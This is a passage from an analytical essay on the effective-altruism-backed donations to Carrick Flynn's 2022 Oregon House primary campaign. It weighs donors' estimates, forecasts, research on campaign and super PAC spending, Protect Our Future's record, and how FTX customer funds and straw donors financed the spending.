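Andrew Snyder-Beattie made that case in the endorsement he posted as ASB within two days of Flynn's announcement. The campaign had raised over $200,000 before it launched and wanted $1 million for the primary, enough to stop worrying about money. Snyder-Beattie had heard that candidates for Congress typically spend more than half their campaign time phoning people to ask for donations. He assumed Flynn would raise the $1 million eventually, so early donors would mainly be buying him time:

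- Reaching the target at once would free more than 250 hours of Flynn's time.
- Those hours would raise his chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points.
- $1,000,000 ÷ 0.02 = $50 million.

The maximum primary gift of $2,900 would have saved Flynn about 44 minutes of fundraising calls and raised his chance of winning by about 1 in 17,000. A gift therefore made sense to anyone who thought his victory would do more good than $50 million in donations.

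Snyder-Beattie thought a victory would easily meet this threshold, because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, 100,000 times as much. But a new member has only one of the 435 votes in the House, so this comparison is weak evidence. The $130 million of pandemic spending he expected from a victory is a more useful figure. It is 2.6 times the threshold, but falls well below it after the tenfold cut he allowed for diminishing returns. However, he seems to have meant his 1-in-500 chance of passing the $65 billion plan as a low figure, and he may have expected other benefits from a victory.

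Flynn reported raising $430,000 in his first ten days, but by the end of March, less than seven weeks before the vote, his campaign had raised $830,000 and was still short of its target. So the gifts probably saved him fewer hours than Snyder-Beattie hoped.

### The assumption that matters most

When a reader asked for his own estimate after the vote, Stein-Perlman guessed that one more dollar raised the chance of winning by about 1 in 500 million in a race with this much money and such a long-shot candidate. He thought a dollar would do more in a cheaper or closer race, and said he would need to look at studies before trusting the number. Snyder-Beattie's figures imply 1 in 50 million per dollar.

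| | Snyder-Beattie, February | Stein-Perlman, May |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning added by $1 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million |
| Chance of winning added by $1 million | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Value a victory must have to justify giving | $50 million | $500 million |
| Added chance of passing the $65 billion plan that would be enough | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| The same, if diminishing returns cut the plan's value tenfold | 1 in 130 | 1 in 13 |

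The whole difference comes from the top row, which shows how much a dollar changes the odds. With Stein-Perlman's number, the $130 million that Snyder-Beattie expected from the pandemic plan is only about a quarter of the threshold. Neither man measured how much spending changes the odds. Another commenter assumed that $1 million buys a 50% chance of winning an ordinary House primary, or 1 in 2 million per dollar. That is 250 times Stein-Perlman's figure, but it is an average over the whole budget, not the effect of one more dollar.

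Snyder-Beattie also wrote before Protect Our Future had bought any advertising, while Stein-Perlman was thinking of a dollar added to a race that already had about $13 million of outside money supporting Flynn. If the first dollars help a candidate more than later ones, both could be roughly right.

A reader of Snyder-Beattie's post asked whether giving was better in expectation than saving a life or two. If $5,800 spent elsewhere would save one life, then by Snyder-Beattie's numbers, Flynn's victory would have had to save about 8,600 lives for a donation of that size to match it. That is less than 1% of the American deaths from COVID. By Stein-Perlman's numbers, his victory would have had to save about 86,000.

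Stein-Perlman nevertheless thought that giving to Flynn was reasonable. He had first written that he wouldn't feel comfortable recommending it. Two and a half days later he still thought Flynn's chances were low, but called donations highly effective in expectation because a victory would be so valuable. He would rather have given to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce long-term risks. If he applied anything like his later figure, he must have valued a victory at hundreds of millions of dollars.

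The case therefore also depends on what a junior member of Congress can achieve, which donors discussed much less than Flynn's chances. A reader who asked in February for an outside estimate seems to have received agreement but no number. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* addressed the question, but not until two months after the vote.

### What forecasters expected

In February, commenters on Snyder-Beattie's post gave Flynn very different odds of winning the primary. Forecasters later estimated his chances on PredictIt, a betting market whose prices can be read as probabilities, and on Metaculus, where *Will Carrick Flynn win the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district?* pooled the estimates of 104 people.

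| Forecaster | Date (2022) | Chance that Flynn would win |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | 3 February | about 5% |
| Ryan Carey | 3 February | better than 20% |
| CarolineJ | 3 February | 30% to 50% |
| Linch | 3 February | about 40% |
| Garrison | 8 February | at least 20% |
| Metaculus | by mid-May | 47% |
| PredictIt | by mid-May | about 50% |

The optimists pointed to Flynn's life story, his fundraising, his campaign team and his Twitter following. Stein-Perlman thought name recognition, government experience and local endorsements mattered more, and Flynn had none of them. Garrison, whose partner worked on the campaign, thought Salinas was the most likely to win.

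Peter Gebauer, another commenter, compared Flynn to Cenk Uygur, the founder of a progressive media outlet, who moved to a California district to run for an open seat in 2020. Uygur spent $1.7 million and got around 6% of the vote. Gebauer acknowledged that Uygur, unlike Flynn, was controversial and abrasive. One case isn't enough to estimate a base rate, but few of the optimists offered any comparison.

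Flynn's defeat is only weak evidence of who was right about his chances. A forecaster who gave him a 5% chance of winning put the chance of a loss at 95%, while one who gave him 47% put it at 53%. An observer who had found the two forecasts equally believable should have become only about 64% confident in the lower one from the loss alone.

Flynn's vote share is more informative. In Metaculus' *What percentage of the vote share will Carrick Flynn receive*, the median forecast was 33%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 22% to 46%. Flynn got 18.4%. Stein-Perlman's rough median in February was 10%, which was too low but closer. He made that estimate before the advertising, when he knew less.

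### Why uncertain does not mean close

In the last days of the race, some supporters took even odds as a sign that the vote would be close and that any help could decide it. A commenter replying to kuhanj in *Why helping the Flynn campaign is especially useful right now* cited the prediction markets and argued that races "don't get much more counterfactual than that". But 50% odds mean only that forecasters can't tell who will win, which can be true whether they expect a near tie or think either candidate might win by 20 points.

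A donor is less likely to change the winner when the margin is harder to predict. Suppose a donor can move the gap between the two leading candidates by one percentage point, and forecasters give each an even chance. If they expect a close result, with a standard deviation of 3 points, that shift changes the winner about 13% of the time. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it does so about 2% of the time. The spread of forecasts on Metaculus implies a standard deviation of about 18 points for Flynn's share alone, so this race was much more like the second case.

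kuhanj relied instead on the poll that had Salinas four points ahead, and called the race "quite tight". But 68% of the voters in that poll supported someone else or had not made up their minds, which left plenty of room for either candidate to pull away. Michael Chen, the Flynn volunteer, added after the vote that many people had already returned their ballots by then, so helping earlier would have been better.

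According to one commenter, people in the movement who worked with political data had reached a similar view, that donations to Flynn were a good investment early in the campaign but no longer worth making later. But the appeals to donors grew more urgent as the vote approached.

### What a direct contribution could do

Snyder-Beattie had argued that large funders could not replace a direct contribution. Jeffrey Ladish made a broader version of this argument in *US Citizens*, a Forum post from 5 May. He had long doubted that politics was a good use of the movement's time, but big donors could now pay for most of the promising organisations working on long-term risks, while contribution limits stopped them from doing the same for a candidate. Ladish admitted that he did not know much about how campaign spending affects election results. A commenter called Zach replied that the effect was about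 zero, then withdrew the claim until he had learned more. The research on that effect is a separate matter from whether a campaign can do more with a dollar than a super PAC can.

A campaign's clearest advantage over an outside group is the price of advertising. The law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election. Outside groups have no such right, and a commenter on *US Citizens* cited reports that they can pay up to six times as much. At that price, the $5.8 million that Protect Our Future spent on television for Flynn would have bought about as much airtime as $1 million from his own campaign. The real ratio in Oregon was probably smaller, but even paying twice the candidate rate would have halved the airtime the PAC got for its money.

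A super PAC also cannot hire a campaign's staff or get its candidate on the ballot. Endorsers, volunteers and journalists use early fundraising to judge whether a candidate is serious, and they are less likely to be impressed by a super PAC's money, which shows the enthusiasm of a few rich people. Flynn's fundraising was a mixed signal, because reporters could see how few of his donors lived in Oregon. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, a 2025 appeal to donors who had returned to politics, uses the same reasoning about early money.

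Stein-Perlman doubted that a dollar given to the campaign was worth even two dollars of PAC money. He reasoned that campaigns wouldn't spend so much on ads if they had far better uses for the money. This would be convincing if campaigns and PACs paid the same prices for ads, but a campaign that can buy a commercial at a third of the PAC's price may find ads an excellent use of money when the PAC does not.

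Protect Our Future's spending also changed the value of individual donations. Aaron Gertler, a former moderator of the Forum, had given $5,800 before Snyder-Beattie's post, and he recommended donating in a comment. He had spoken to two members of the campaign team, read about the district and looked over Flynn's work history. He thought the odds were poor but the opportunity was still strong. After the vote he wrote that if he had known a PAC would spend millions, there was "some chance" that he would not have donated. The possibility had not occurred to him because he had just spoken by phone with a campaign that was obviously short of money and staff.

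Stein-Perlman was not surprised that Protect Our Future joined in, only by how much it spent. A PAC's millions can make a direct contribution more valuable, by giving an unknown candidate a realistic chance, or less valuable, because additional money then makes little difference. Donors could have asked in February which was more likely, since they knew that Bankman-Fried cared about pandemics, had a fortune and was interested in primaries.

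### Whether anyone could disagree

Critics of how the community had made its decision were often more worried about future gifts than about this one. Under Snyder-Beattie's post, Ryan Carey had warned that local media could pick up anything people wrote about the race, and had advised thinking twice before posting. On 4 February, Oliver Habryka, who had doubted the claim about lives saved, objected that combining this warning with a glowing endorsement was bad for honest discussion. He wrote that anyone who criticised Flynn would be "pretty severely socially punished by various community leaders", so readers should expect negative evidence to be missing.

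Habryka also objected that the endorsement mixed different kinds of facts. Flynn's poor childhood made him sympathetic and might help him with voters, but a donor could learn little from it about how he would do in office. Habryka wanted readers to be able to distinguish a candidate who was good by the movement's standards from one who was good by everybody else's, and they couldn't do that from the post. He still expected Flynn to be much better than the people already in Congress.

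Carey replied that he was asking for basic cultural and political sensitivity, and that people were free to dispute Snyder-Beattie's claims. After a private conversation, Habryka accepted that he had read the warning as stronger than Carey intended.

His prediction about missing evidence proved more accurate than his explanation for it. Chen had kept quiet about the mostly negative press coverage and his other concerns, mainly because he feared that the media would pick up his criticism. He later realized that this made no sense for problems newspapers had already reported. He also assumed that other people had a good reason for their silence, and that forecasters had already accounted for the bad press. If many forecasters were supporters who reasoned like this, each was relying on others to account for the problems when nobody was doing so.

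One commenter on *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* offered a different explanation. They thought a well-argued post against donating would have been popular, but that no one person had the time, the arguments and the motive to write it. They gave Habryka's view more weight after someone told them that fear of angering people had been one reason for staying quiet. Some people were openly sceptical, and Stein-Perlman's February comment was well received, with a score of 49 on the Forum's voting system, although he complained that readers had voted down other sound criticisms.

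### Following prominent donors

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized influential members of the community. Several had announced gifts of $5,800, and some had urged others to give. He thought it was almost irresponsible to do this without at least roughly estimating what the money would change and checking the estimate with a few people who understood elections. He guessed that most donors had done neither. He wanted the community to be especially careful with causes that felt tribal.

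Critics pointed out that Snyder-Beattie had published an estimate. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was better than nothing but thought it much too optimistic. Others noted that most people who give to the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell don't study the evidence either but trust experts, and that knowledgeable people had thought hard about this race. The comparison is only partly fair, because GiveWell publishes detailed models and has a long record, while nobody had a record of electing effective altruists to Congress. Another critic asked why Stein-Perlman had not published his own analysis when it could have influenced the money. He accepted the point but said most of the rush to give had happened within a day.

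Gertler regretted his wording. He had meant to share his enthusiasm, not to persuade anyone, and wished he had described the gift as one option to consider. He doubted that a serious critic would have lost much standing, but he agreed that poor arguments for a cause met less scrutiny on the Forum than poor arguments against it.

Daniel Eth, who had given the maximum himself and urged others to give, made a similar criticism in the seventh lesson of *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*. He thought that as the vote approached, some supporters argued out of tribal feeling or a wish to do something. For example, some claimed that even odds on PredictIt meant a close race, a mistake he believed they would have spotted in another context. He did not think this had led to any terrible decisions, but he advised people to screen arguments harder as enthusiasm rose. He also strongly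 recommended that others writing about the race get feedback from other effective altruists first, partly because outsiders were reading. This probably made posts more careful, but it also gave people with unwelcome opinions another reason not to post.

### Whether the bet was worth repeating

One commenter on Eth's post called the campaign "a bet we'd take again" and priced it. The commenter assumed that $13 million had raised Flynn's chance in the primary from 5% to 30%, and that he would then have had an 80% chance in November:

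$13 million ÷ (0.25 × 0.80) = $65 million per expected seat.

The commenter rounded this to $60 million and thought it a fair price for a member of Congress who cared deeply about pandemics.

Others objected that Bankman-Fried could have spent any amount between nothing and $13 million. One guessed that $3 million might have been enough to give Flynn a 25% to 28% chance of winning. If it had raised his chance to 27%, the first $3 million would have cost about $17 million per expected seat, and the remaining $10 million about $417 million. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* similarly concluded that a little seed money wins primaries, "not a tsunami of cash", after finding that a published model would have given Flynn about an 85% chance. The starting figure was also doubtful, because the forecasters may have included many of Flynn's admirers. If his real chance was about 10%, as Carey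 judged in hindsight, the whole $13 million cost $325 million per expected seat.

The commenter found this last objection frustrating because forecasts are easy to dismiss afterwards and these were the best available at the time. That is a fair defence of the decision to support Flynn, but it does not justify the late spending, since the objection about diminishing returns would apply equally if he had won.

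The commenter also argued that other candidates would notice how much money had gone to an unknown who cared about pandemics, and might back pandemic legislation hoping for similar help. Another commenter, MHarris, asked how much it was worth to elect people who had adopted the cause in the hope of campaign money.

Eth thought the information alone might have been worth the cost. Supporters of this view said the campaign had learned how much money it could raise and how many people would turn up to make calls, which nobody could have looked up. Matthew Dahlhausen thought half an hour with a Democratic strategist would have provided the same information and probably a better forecast. An Oregonian writing before the vote resented seeing the district's first open seat "turned into an experiment" with huge sums of money.

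Information from the campaign was valuable only if it improved a later decision. In May 2022 this looked likely, because Bankman-Fried thought effective altruists could usefully spend something like $1 billion on politics every two years. Lessons that made one such programme 1.3% more effective would have been worth $13 million. His company collapsed six months later, before he could run a programme on that scale.

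## Whether outside money wins primaries, and whether its source loses votes

Flynn's donors assumed that advertising wins votes in an obscure primary, and critics of the money assumed that voters turn against a candidate when they learn who is paying. Researchers have studied the first assumption fairly well, though seldom in races like Oregon's. They have much less evidence on the second. Protect Our Future's other races are relevant to both because the same donor funded them all.

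### Money and likely winners

The candidate who raises the most money usually wins a contested primary. Bonica's *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (2016) uses data on the 5,005 people who ran for Congress from 2010 to 2014. Picking the biggest fundraiser in each contested primary identified the winner 79% of the time, compared with 58% for a model that used previous office, education, occupation, ideology and the character of the district.

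These figures do not show that the money caused the victories, because a popular candidate will attract both donations and votes. The Institute for Free Speech's *Money's Not Enough* (2022) makes this point about general elections. In 2020 the average House incumbent raised over $2.7 million and the average challenger a little over $400,000, and 96% of congressional incumbents won. The institute thinks name recognition and existing supporters explain both the money and the wins. It is an advocacy group that opposes limits on political money, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the same objection applies to Bonica's 79%.

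Bonica's data on lawyers are some evidence that money also has an effect of its own. Among non-incumbent House candidates, lawyers raised an average of $96,098 in their first 90 days, compared with $44,012 for everyone else, and an unusually large share of the lawyers' money came from other lawyers. Lawyers were 54 times as likely as the average citizen to run for Congress and 99 times as likely to serve in it. Yet surveys show that the public thinks poorly of the profession, and in one experiment respondents rated candidates lower if they had a background in law. If voters don't prefer candidates who are lawyers, those candidates probably succeed partly because they have friends and colleagues who can afford to donate. But lawyers may also have better contacts among party leaders, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

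Flynn's early fundraising looked strong. He reported raising $430,000 in his first ten days, while graduates of elite law schools raised $145,726 on average in their first 90. Like theirs, his early money came largely through personal connections.

The calculation that gave Flynn about an 85% chance of winning added the super PAC's spending to his own funds, whereas Bonica counted only what candidates raised themselves. By that measure, Flynn's $1.1 million was not the largest sum in the race if self-funding counts, because Cody Reynolds put in $2.7 million of his own money. Reynolds finished third with 11% of the vote.

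Early money can also narrow the field before anyone votes. *Early Money and Strategic Candidate Exit* (Thomsen 2025) finds that it signals which candidates are viable, and that experienced candidates drop out in response. In Oregon, Salinas, Teresa Alonso Leon and Loretta Smith had all held office, but all three stayed in, perhaps because most of the money behind Flynn came from a super PAC.

### What experiments show about persuasion

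Experiments avoid the problem of money following likely winners, because researchers choose at random which voters receive a message. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and quasi-experiments with nine new ones. In the existing studies, contact during the last two months of a general election raised a candidate's support among the voters it reached by 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). They attribute the small effect to most voters following the party label by then.

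A primary has no party label to follow, so Kalla and Broockman expected persuasion to work better there. Their seven estimates from primaries average 4.5 points:

| Method | Effect on support (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated phone calls | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| Mail | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Mail and phone | 2.3 | −5.2 to 9.8 |
| Mail (a 1975 study) | 8.8 | −6.5 to 24.1 |
| Canvassing | 18.3 | −7.2 to 43.8 |
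| Phone calls | 18.6 | 2.9 to 34.3 |
| Canvassing by the candidate | 42.3 | 5.1 to 79.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

Kalla and Broockman call the effects in primaries clear and significant, but the interval around this average includes zero. The three largest estimates all come from one study, and the two most precise are 0.4 and 1.4 points. Their 23 estimates from ballot measure campaigns, which also lack party labels, are more convincing, with an average of 3.2 points and an interval from 1.4 to 5.0.

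None of the primary experiments tested television, on which Protect Our Future spent more than half of its money in Oregon. In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Kalla and Broockman say they have the least evidence on television ads. They also point out that experiments like these measure the effect of additional contact, not of a whole campaign. A flyer that wins over one voter in 70 will probably have less effect on someone who has already received several a week for months.

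Early persuasion can also wear off. In one television experiment that Kalla and Broockman included, ads that ran more than two months before a general election raised support by 5.4 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the later measurement was −0.2 points. Kalla and Broockman thought persuasion might fade in primaries too, but they had not tested this. Protect Our Future bought about $1.9 million of its advertising for Flynn more than two months before the vote, so some of its early effect may have faded.

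The best evidence on television advertising in primaries comes from presidential races. In *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, Bird and Peress (2025) used the fact that television markets cross state lines, so viewers whose own state is not about to vote still see ads meant for a neighbouring state. This gives a fair test because the campaigns were not targeting those viewers. The data cover more than 800,000 survey respondents from 2000 to 2016. In an evenly matched two-candidate race, showing everyone ten more positive ads raised a candidate's share by 1.7 to 3.0 points.

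Less popular candidates gain less. Bird and Peress use a standard model of choice in which each candidate has a level of appeal, u, and candidate j's share of the vote is

e^(u_j) ÷ (e^(u_1) + e^(u_2) + … + e^(u_J)).

Their estimates for the two-candidate race imply that ten ads per person add between 0.07 and 0.12 to u. That would raise a candidate at 50% by 1.7 to 3.0 points, but one at 5% by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

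If Flynn would have won 5% with no advertising, the model implies that everyone would have had to see about 120 to 210 ads to raise him to 18.4%. Barack Obama, the heaviest advertiser in the data, bought enough ads in the 2008 primary for each person in the average market to see about 48. The model probably understates the effect of Flynn's first ads, because he started out almost unknown, while even minor presidential candidates get news coverage. Still, it suggests that raising an unknown candidate to the top of a crowded field takes a very large amount of television advertising.

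Bird and Peress also found that negative ads helped the candidate running them more than positive ads did, and that only candidates who were already polling well lost support when attacked. Salinas was one of the leaders, so Protect Our Future's attack could have hurt her. But with nine candidates in the race, any votes she lost could have gone to someone other than Flynn.

### Outside money and the candidate's own

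Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, estimated the effect of candidates' own spending and that of super PACs separately, using House elections from 2002 to 2018. Cox's model assumes that the effect grows with the square root of spending, so a group must spend four times as much to double its effect. The estimates for primaries are:

| | Candidate's own spending | Super PAC spending |
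|---|---|---|
| Republican primaries | 0.027 (0.018 to 0.037) | 0.021 (0.007 to 0.035) |
| Democratic primaries | 0.042 (0.029 to 0.054) | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.014) |

Higher numbers mean more votes for a given sum, and the brackets give 95% intervals. Super PAC spending was nearly as effective as candidate spending in Republican primaries and had no detectable effect in Democratic ones. Cox suggests that candidates get more votes for their money because they pay lower advertising rates, keep to their message and attack less often.

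Even at the top of the range for Democratic primaries, a super PAC would have to spend about eight times as much as a candidate to have the same effect:

(0.0415 ÷ 0.0143)² ≈ 8.4.

Protect Our Future's $10.5 million for Flynn would then have done about as much as $1.2 million in his campaign's own account. At the middle estimate, a ratio of 93 to 1, it would have done about as much as $112,000.

The estimates in the table would be too high if super PACs tend to back likely winners, and too low if they tend to support candidates in trouble. For general elections, Cox isolated the effect of spending by using changes in the incomes of donors in other states, which should be unrelated to a local candidate's popularity. That method worked less well for primaries, so the table's estimates don't use it. The data also end four years before the Oregon race, and super PACs spent in only 13% of primaries.

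Kenkel and Meisels, who also model outside spending, point to another difficulty. Spending on one side may provoke spending on the other, as it did in Oregon when BOLD PAC responded to House Majority PAC.

Candidates backed by outside money have a mixed record in recent primaries. The Colorado Sun (2024) counted ten Democratic legislative primaries in which super PACs backed the more moderate candidate, and those candidates won eight. In New York City's 2025 primaries, outside groups spent a record $46 million, but their preferred candidates lost most of the competitive races, according to Citizens Union (2025), a group that campaigns for cleaner government.

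These records are weak evidence of what the money did, because the groups chose where to spend it. In 2024 a super PAC linked to a pro-Israel organisation spent against two progressive House members, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, who lost their primaries. Ilhan Omar, another member of their group, won without facing that spending. The super PAC may have beaten Bowman and Bush, or it may have picked them because they were already vulnerable. Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, told NPR Illinois (2024) that a super PAC has significant power but cannot buy the outcome, because otherwise Michael Bloomberg would have become president.

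As outside money becomes more common, there are also fewer races without it to compare. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that outside groups paid for 29% of the broadcast and digital advertising in Texas's congressional runoffs in 2020, 50% in 2022 and 89% in 2026.

Whether the local party is united may matter as much as the amount of money. In *Illinois’ Democratic Primaries*, written for a group that wants to change how primaries work, Barton (2026) argues from that state's 2026 results that outside money wins most reliably when the traditional local coalition is divided. Salinas had the support of the governor, a large union and Planned Parenthood, so the Oregon primary was more like the races in which Barton saw outside money fail.

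### Whether voters punish the source

Most research on an ad's sponsor concerns attack ads, and it suggests that these can work better when they come from an outside group. Bird and Peress summarise two of these studies. Brooks and Murov (2012) argued that attacks by candidates are less effective because voters may resent them. Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) argued that attacks by independent groups work especially well because voters are less likely to connect them with the candidate who benefits.

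In a review of the effects of super PACs, Goodliffe and Herrnson report that voters have trouble telling an outside group's message from a candidate's and may hold candidates responsible for promises and attacks the candidates did not control. Voters are especially likely to confuse the two when a group concentrates on a single issue. A candidate may therefore be blamed for an outside ad even when voters know nothing about who funded it.

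These studies don't settle whether voters hold a known donor against a candidate even when the ads are positive, as Flynn's critics claimed. Voters can only do this if they find out who the donor is, and in many primaries they don't. NOTUS, a Washington news site, found in 2026 that the funders of most outside advertising in Democratic congressional primaries were unknown. In Oregon, though, the local press named Bankman-Fried within days of the first ads.

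Porter and Steelman found that newcomers who had more money from outside their district early on did better, so there is no sign of a general penalty for such donations. But few voters check where a candidate's donations came from. Flynn's voters could learn this without checking, because Willamette Week reported how many of his donors were from Oregon.

For resentment of the money to explain Flynn's defeat by sending his voters to Salinas, it must have moved at least the 6,525 people whose votes could have reversed the result:

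6,525 ÷ (13,052 + 6,525) = 33%.

For opposition to his backers to explain Flynn's loss to Andrea Salinas, a third of the people who would otherwise have voted for him would have had to choose her instead. If the voters he lost had scattered among the other candidates or not voted, he would have had to lose half. A penalty that large is hard to believe, because most of the better measured effects of campaign messages are a few points or less. A smaller penalty could still have cancelled much of what the advertising gained.

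### Protect Our Future's 18 candidates

Protect Our Future spent $23.3 million supporting 18 Democrats in House primaries in 2022. The sums in the table cover the purchases that ProPublica lists up to 19 August, four days before the last of these primaries.

| Candidate | Seat | PAC's support ($ thousands) | Position before the race | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrick Flynn | OR-6 | 10,453 | No elected office | Lost |
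| Lucy McBath | GA-7 | 1,919 | Member of Congress | Won |
| Jasmine Crockett | TX-30 | 1,445 | State representative | Won in a runoff |
| Adam Hollier | MI-13 | 1,057 | State senator | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | NC-4 | 1,040 | State senator | Won |
| Shontel Brown | OH-11 | 1,010 | Member of Congress | Won |
| Robert Garcia | CA-42 | 1,003 | Mayor | Won |
| Morgan McGarvey | KY-3 | 972 | State senator | Won |
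| Maxwell Frost | FL-10 | 963 | No elected office | Won |
| Joshua Lafazan | NY-3 | 711 | County legislator | Lost |
| Francis Conole | NY-22 | 510 | No elected office | Won |
| Sydney Kamlager | CA-37 | 501 | State senator | Won |
| Jonathan Jackson | IL-1 | 500 | No elected office | Won |
| Nikki Budzinski | IL-13 | 263 | No elected office | Won |
| Jared Moskowitz | FL-23 | 262 | County commissioner | Won |
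| Laura Gillen | NY-4 | 251 | Former town supervisor | Won |
| Robert Menendez | NJ-8 | 250 | No elected office | Won |
| Jesús García | IL-4 | 200 | Member of Congress | Unopposed |

Garcia and Kamlager ran in California's primaries, where candidates of all parties compete and the top two advance. Both came first.

Fifteen of the 18 candidates Protect Our Future supported won their primaries, but the group spent $12.2 million, or 52% of the money, supporting the three who lost. Conole and Gillen then lost in November, and the other 13 nominees went to Congress. Protect Our Future had spent $10.3 million supporting those 13 combined, slightly less than it spent supporting Flynn alone.

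Protect Our Future seems to have got a good return on everyone except Flynn, though much of the money went to candidates who would probably have won anyway. McBath, Brown and García were sitting members of Congress, though McBath had to beat another incumbent and Brown faced a well-known challenger. García had no opponent, so the $200,000 spent on his behalf cannot have won him the nomination. Menendez was the son of a US senator and faced only minor opposition.

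Protect Our Future backed 14 candidates besides Flynn and the three incumbents, and 12 of them won. Bonica's rule of picking the biggest fundraiser would be right about 11 times in 14, so someone could have roughly matched the PAC's record by choosing candidates well and spending nothing.

The timing of its ad purchases also suggests that the PAC often waited to see who looked strong. It first bought ads for Jackson two weeks before the Illinois primary and for Menendez eight days before New Jersey's, when polls and endorsements could already have shown who was ahead. It began buying ads for Flynn twelve weeks before his primary, when there was much less evidence of who was ahead.

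Other groups also supported some of Protect Our Future's candidates. According to The Block's *Win some, lose some* (2022), a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry reported spending $491,000 on television for Jackson in the last days of the race, almost as much as Protect Our Future spent on him in total. A PAC funded largely by Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, spent nearly $2.4 million supporting the incumbent Republican Rodney Davis, who still lost to another incumbent.

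The table is more useful for judging whether the source of the money loses votes, because every candidate had the same main donor. Fourteen of them won contested primaries, so Bankman-Fried's backing was not enough to lose a race. It could still have lost each winner some votes without changing the result. Only Flynn received more than $2 million, so the table has no other example of one donor dominating a race to that extent.

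The full list also weakens Eth's argument, made in May, that Flynn's inexperience set him apart. Five of the six candidates who had never held elected office won, as did 10 of the 12 who had; Hollier and Lafazan lost. One of the newcomers, Frost, was a 25-year-old activist who won a crowded primary with nearly $1 million from the PAC, but he had grown up and organised in Orlando. Jackson and Menendez had famous fathers, and Budzinski had worked for the governor of Illinois. Most of the successful newcomers had some standing with local voters or the party, which Flynn lacked.

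Protect Our Future endorsed nearly two dozen candidates but spent money on only 18. Of the others, Gil Villegas lost a House primary in Illinois and Alex Bores won a primary for the New York State Assembly. There are too few of these unfunded candidates to show what the spending added, and the PAC presumably had reasons for not spending on them.

### What would settle the two questions

Counting wins will probably never show how much super PAC spending helps candidates. Protect Our Future spent money in only 18 races. If such spending raised a candidate's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, a study that assigned the money at random would need about 350 races with it and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

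Counting votes is much more efficient. Protect Our Future spent about $871,000 on mail for Flynn. It could have sent none to a random tenth of the district's precincts and compared his vote share there with his share elsewhere. A PAC can vary digital advertising by postcode in the same way. Television is harder to test because everyone in a market sees the same broadcast, but a PAC working in many races could vary when its ads start. With experiments like these, Protect Our Future would have known in March whether another $1 million in April was worth spending. A PAC that varied the amount each precinct received could also find the point at which more spending stops winning votes, which is what Flynn's supporters and critics disagreed about most.

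Testing whether the source of the money loses votes requires a different experiment. Researchers could show likely primary voters the same positive ad and randomly vary what they learn about its funding. Some would learn nothing, some would see only the name Protect Our Future, and others would read that nearly all the money came from a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas. Changing the stated sum from $1 million to $10 million would test Eth's claim that voters barely notice the amount. A version naming a dozen donors would test whether spreading the cost loses fewer votes.

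The result would also depend on how many voters knew about the donor. If learning that Bankman-Fried was funding the ads made 20% of Flynn's potential supporters abandon him, but only 10% knew, he would have lost 2% of them. Pollsters could have measured awareness by asking Oregonians who they thought was paying for the ads, but no public poll of the race seems to have included that question.

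## What the collapse of FTX changed

In May 2022 Oregonians could learn from the local news that Bankman-Fried was paying for most of Flynn's ads, but not where he was getting the money. That began to come out on 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk published a balance sheet from his trading company, Alameda Research. Alameda was solvent only if a digital currency that FTX had created was worth billions of dollars, and Alameda would have struggled to sell it. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them all. Both companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, three days after Salinas won the general election.

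### How customers' deposits reached politics

FTX had promised customers that it would keep their deposits separate from its own money. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which prosecuted Bankman-Fried, explained how he broke that promise in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024). Political gifts took this route:

1. Customers who paid in dollars wired them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, some of them in the name of a shell company called North Dimension.
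2. Alameda could also draw on deposits held at the exchange, because FTX's software exempted it from the limits on other customers and gave it a $65 billion line of credit.
3. Alameda transferred money to the personal bank accounts of Bankman-Fried, Nishad Singh, who ran engineering at FTX, and Ryan Salame, who ran its Bahamian affiliate. It recorded the transfers as loans or expenses, though most had no written agreement, interest rate or collateral.
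4. The money then passed quickly from the personal accounts to campaigns and PACs.

Prosecutors put the total at more than $100 million and told the judge that all of it came from Alameda, "and ultimately customers". Two months later, in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) on Salame, they claimed only that at least some of the money had come from customers. The later claim is safer, because FTX also earned trading fees and nobody can say which dollars in a mixed account bought a particular ad. Bankman-Fried gave Protect Our Future $23 million during the period prosecutors described, so customers' deposits probably paid for at least part of the advertising in Oregon.

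### The straw donors

Bankman-Fried wanted to give to both parties, but Salame told a confidant that people in one party wouldn't talk to a donor to the other. Salame therefore made the Republican donations in his own name. Singh made some of the other donations in his, because Bankman-Fried did not want to be known as a left-wing partisan. This made both men straw donors, people who give someone else's money in their own names, which is illegal in the US. It also let Bankman-Fried get around the contribution limits for dozens of candidates he had already given to.

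Prosecutors counted more than 300 contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that were unlawful because they went through a straw donor or were paid for by a corporation.

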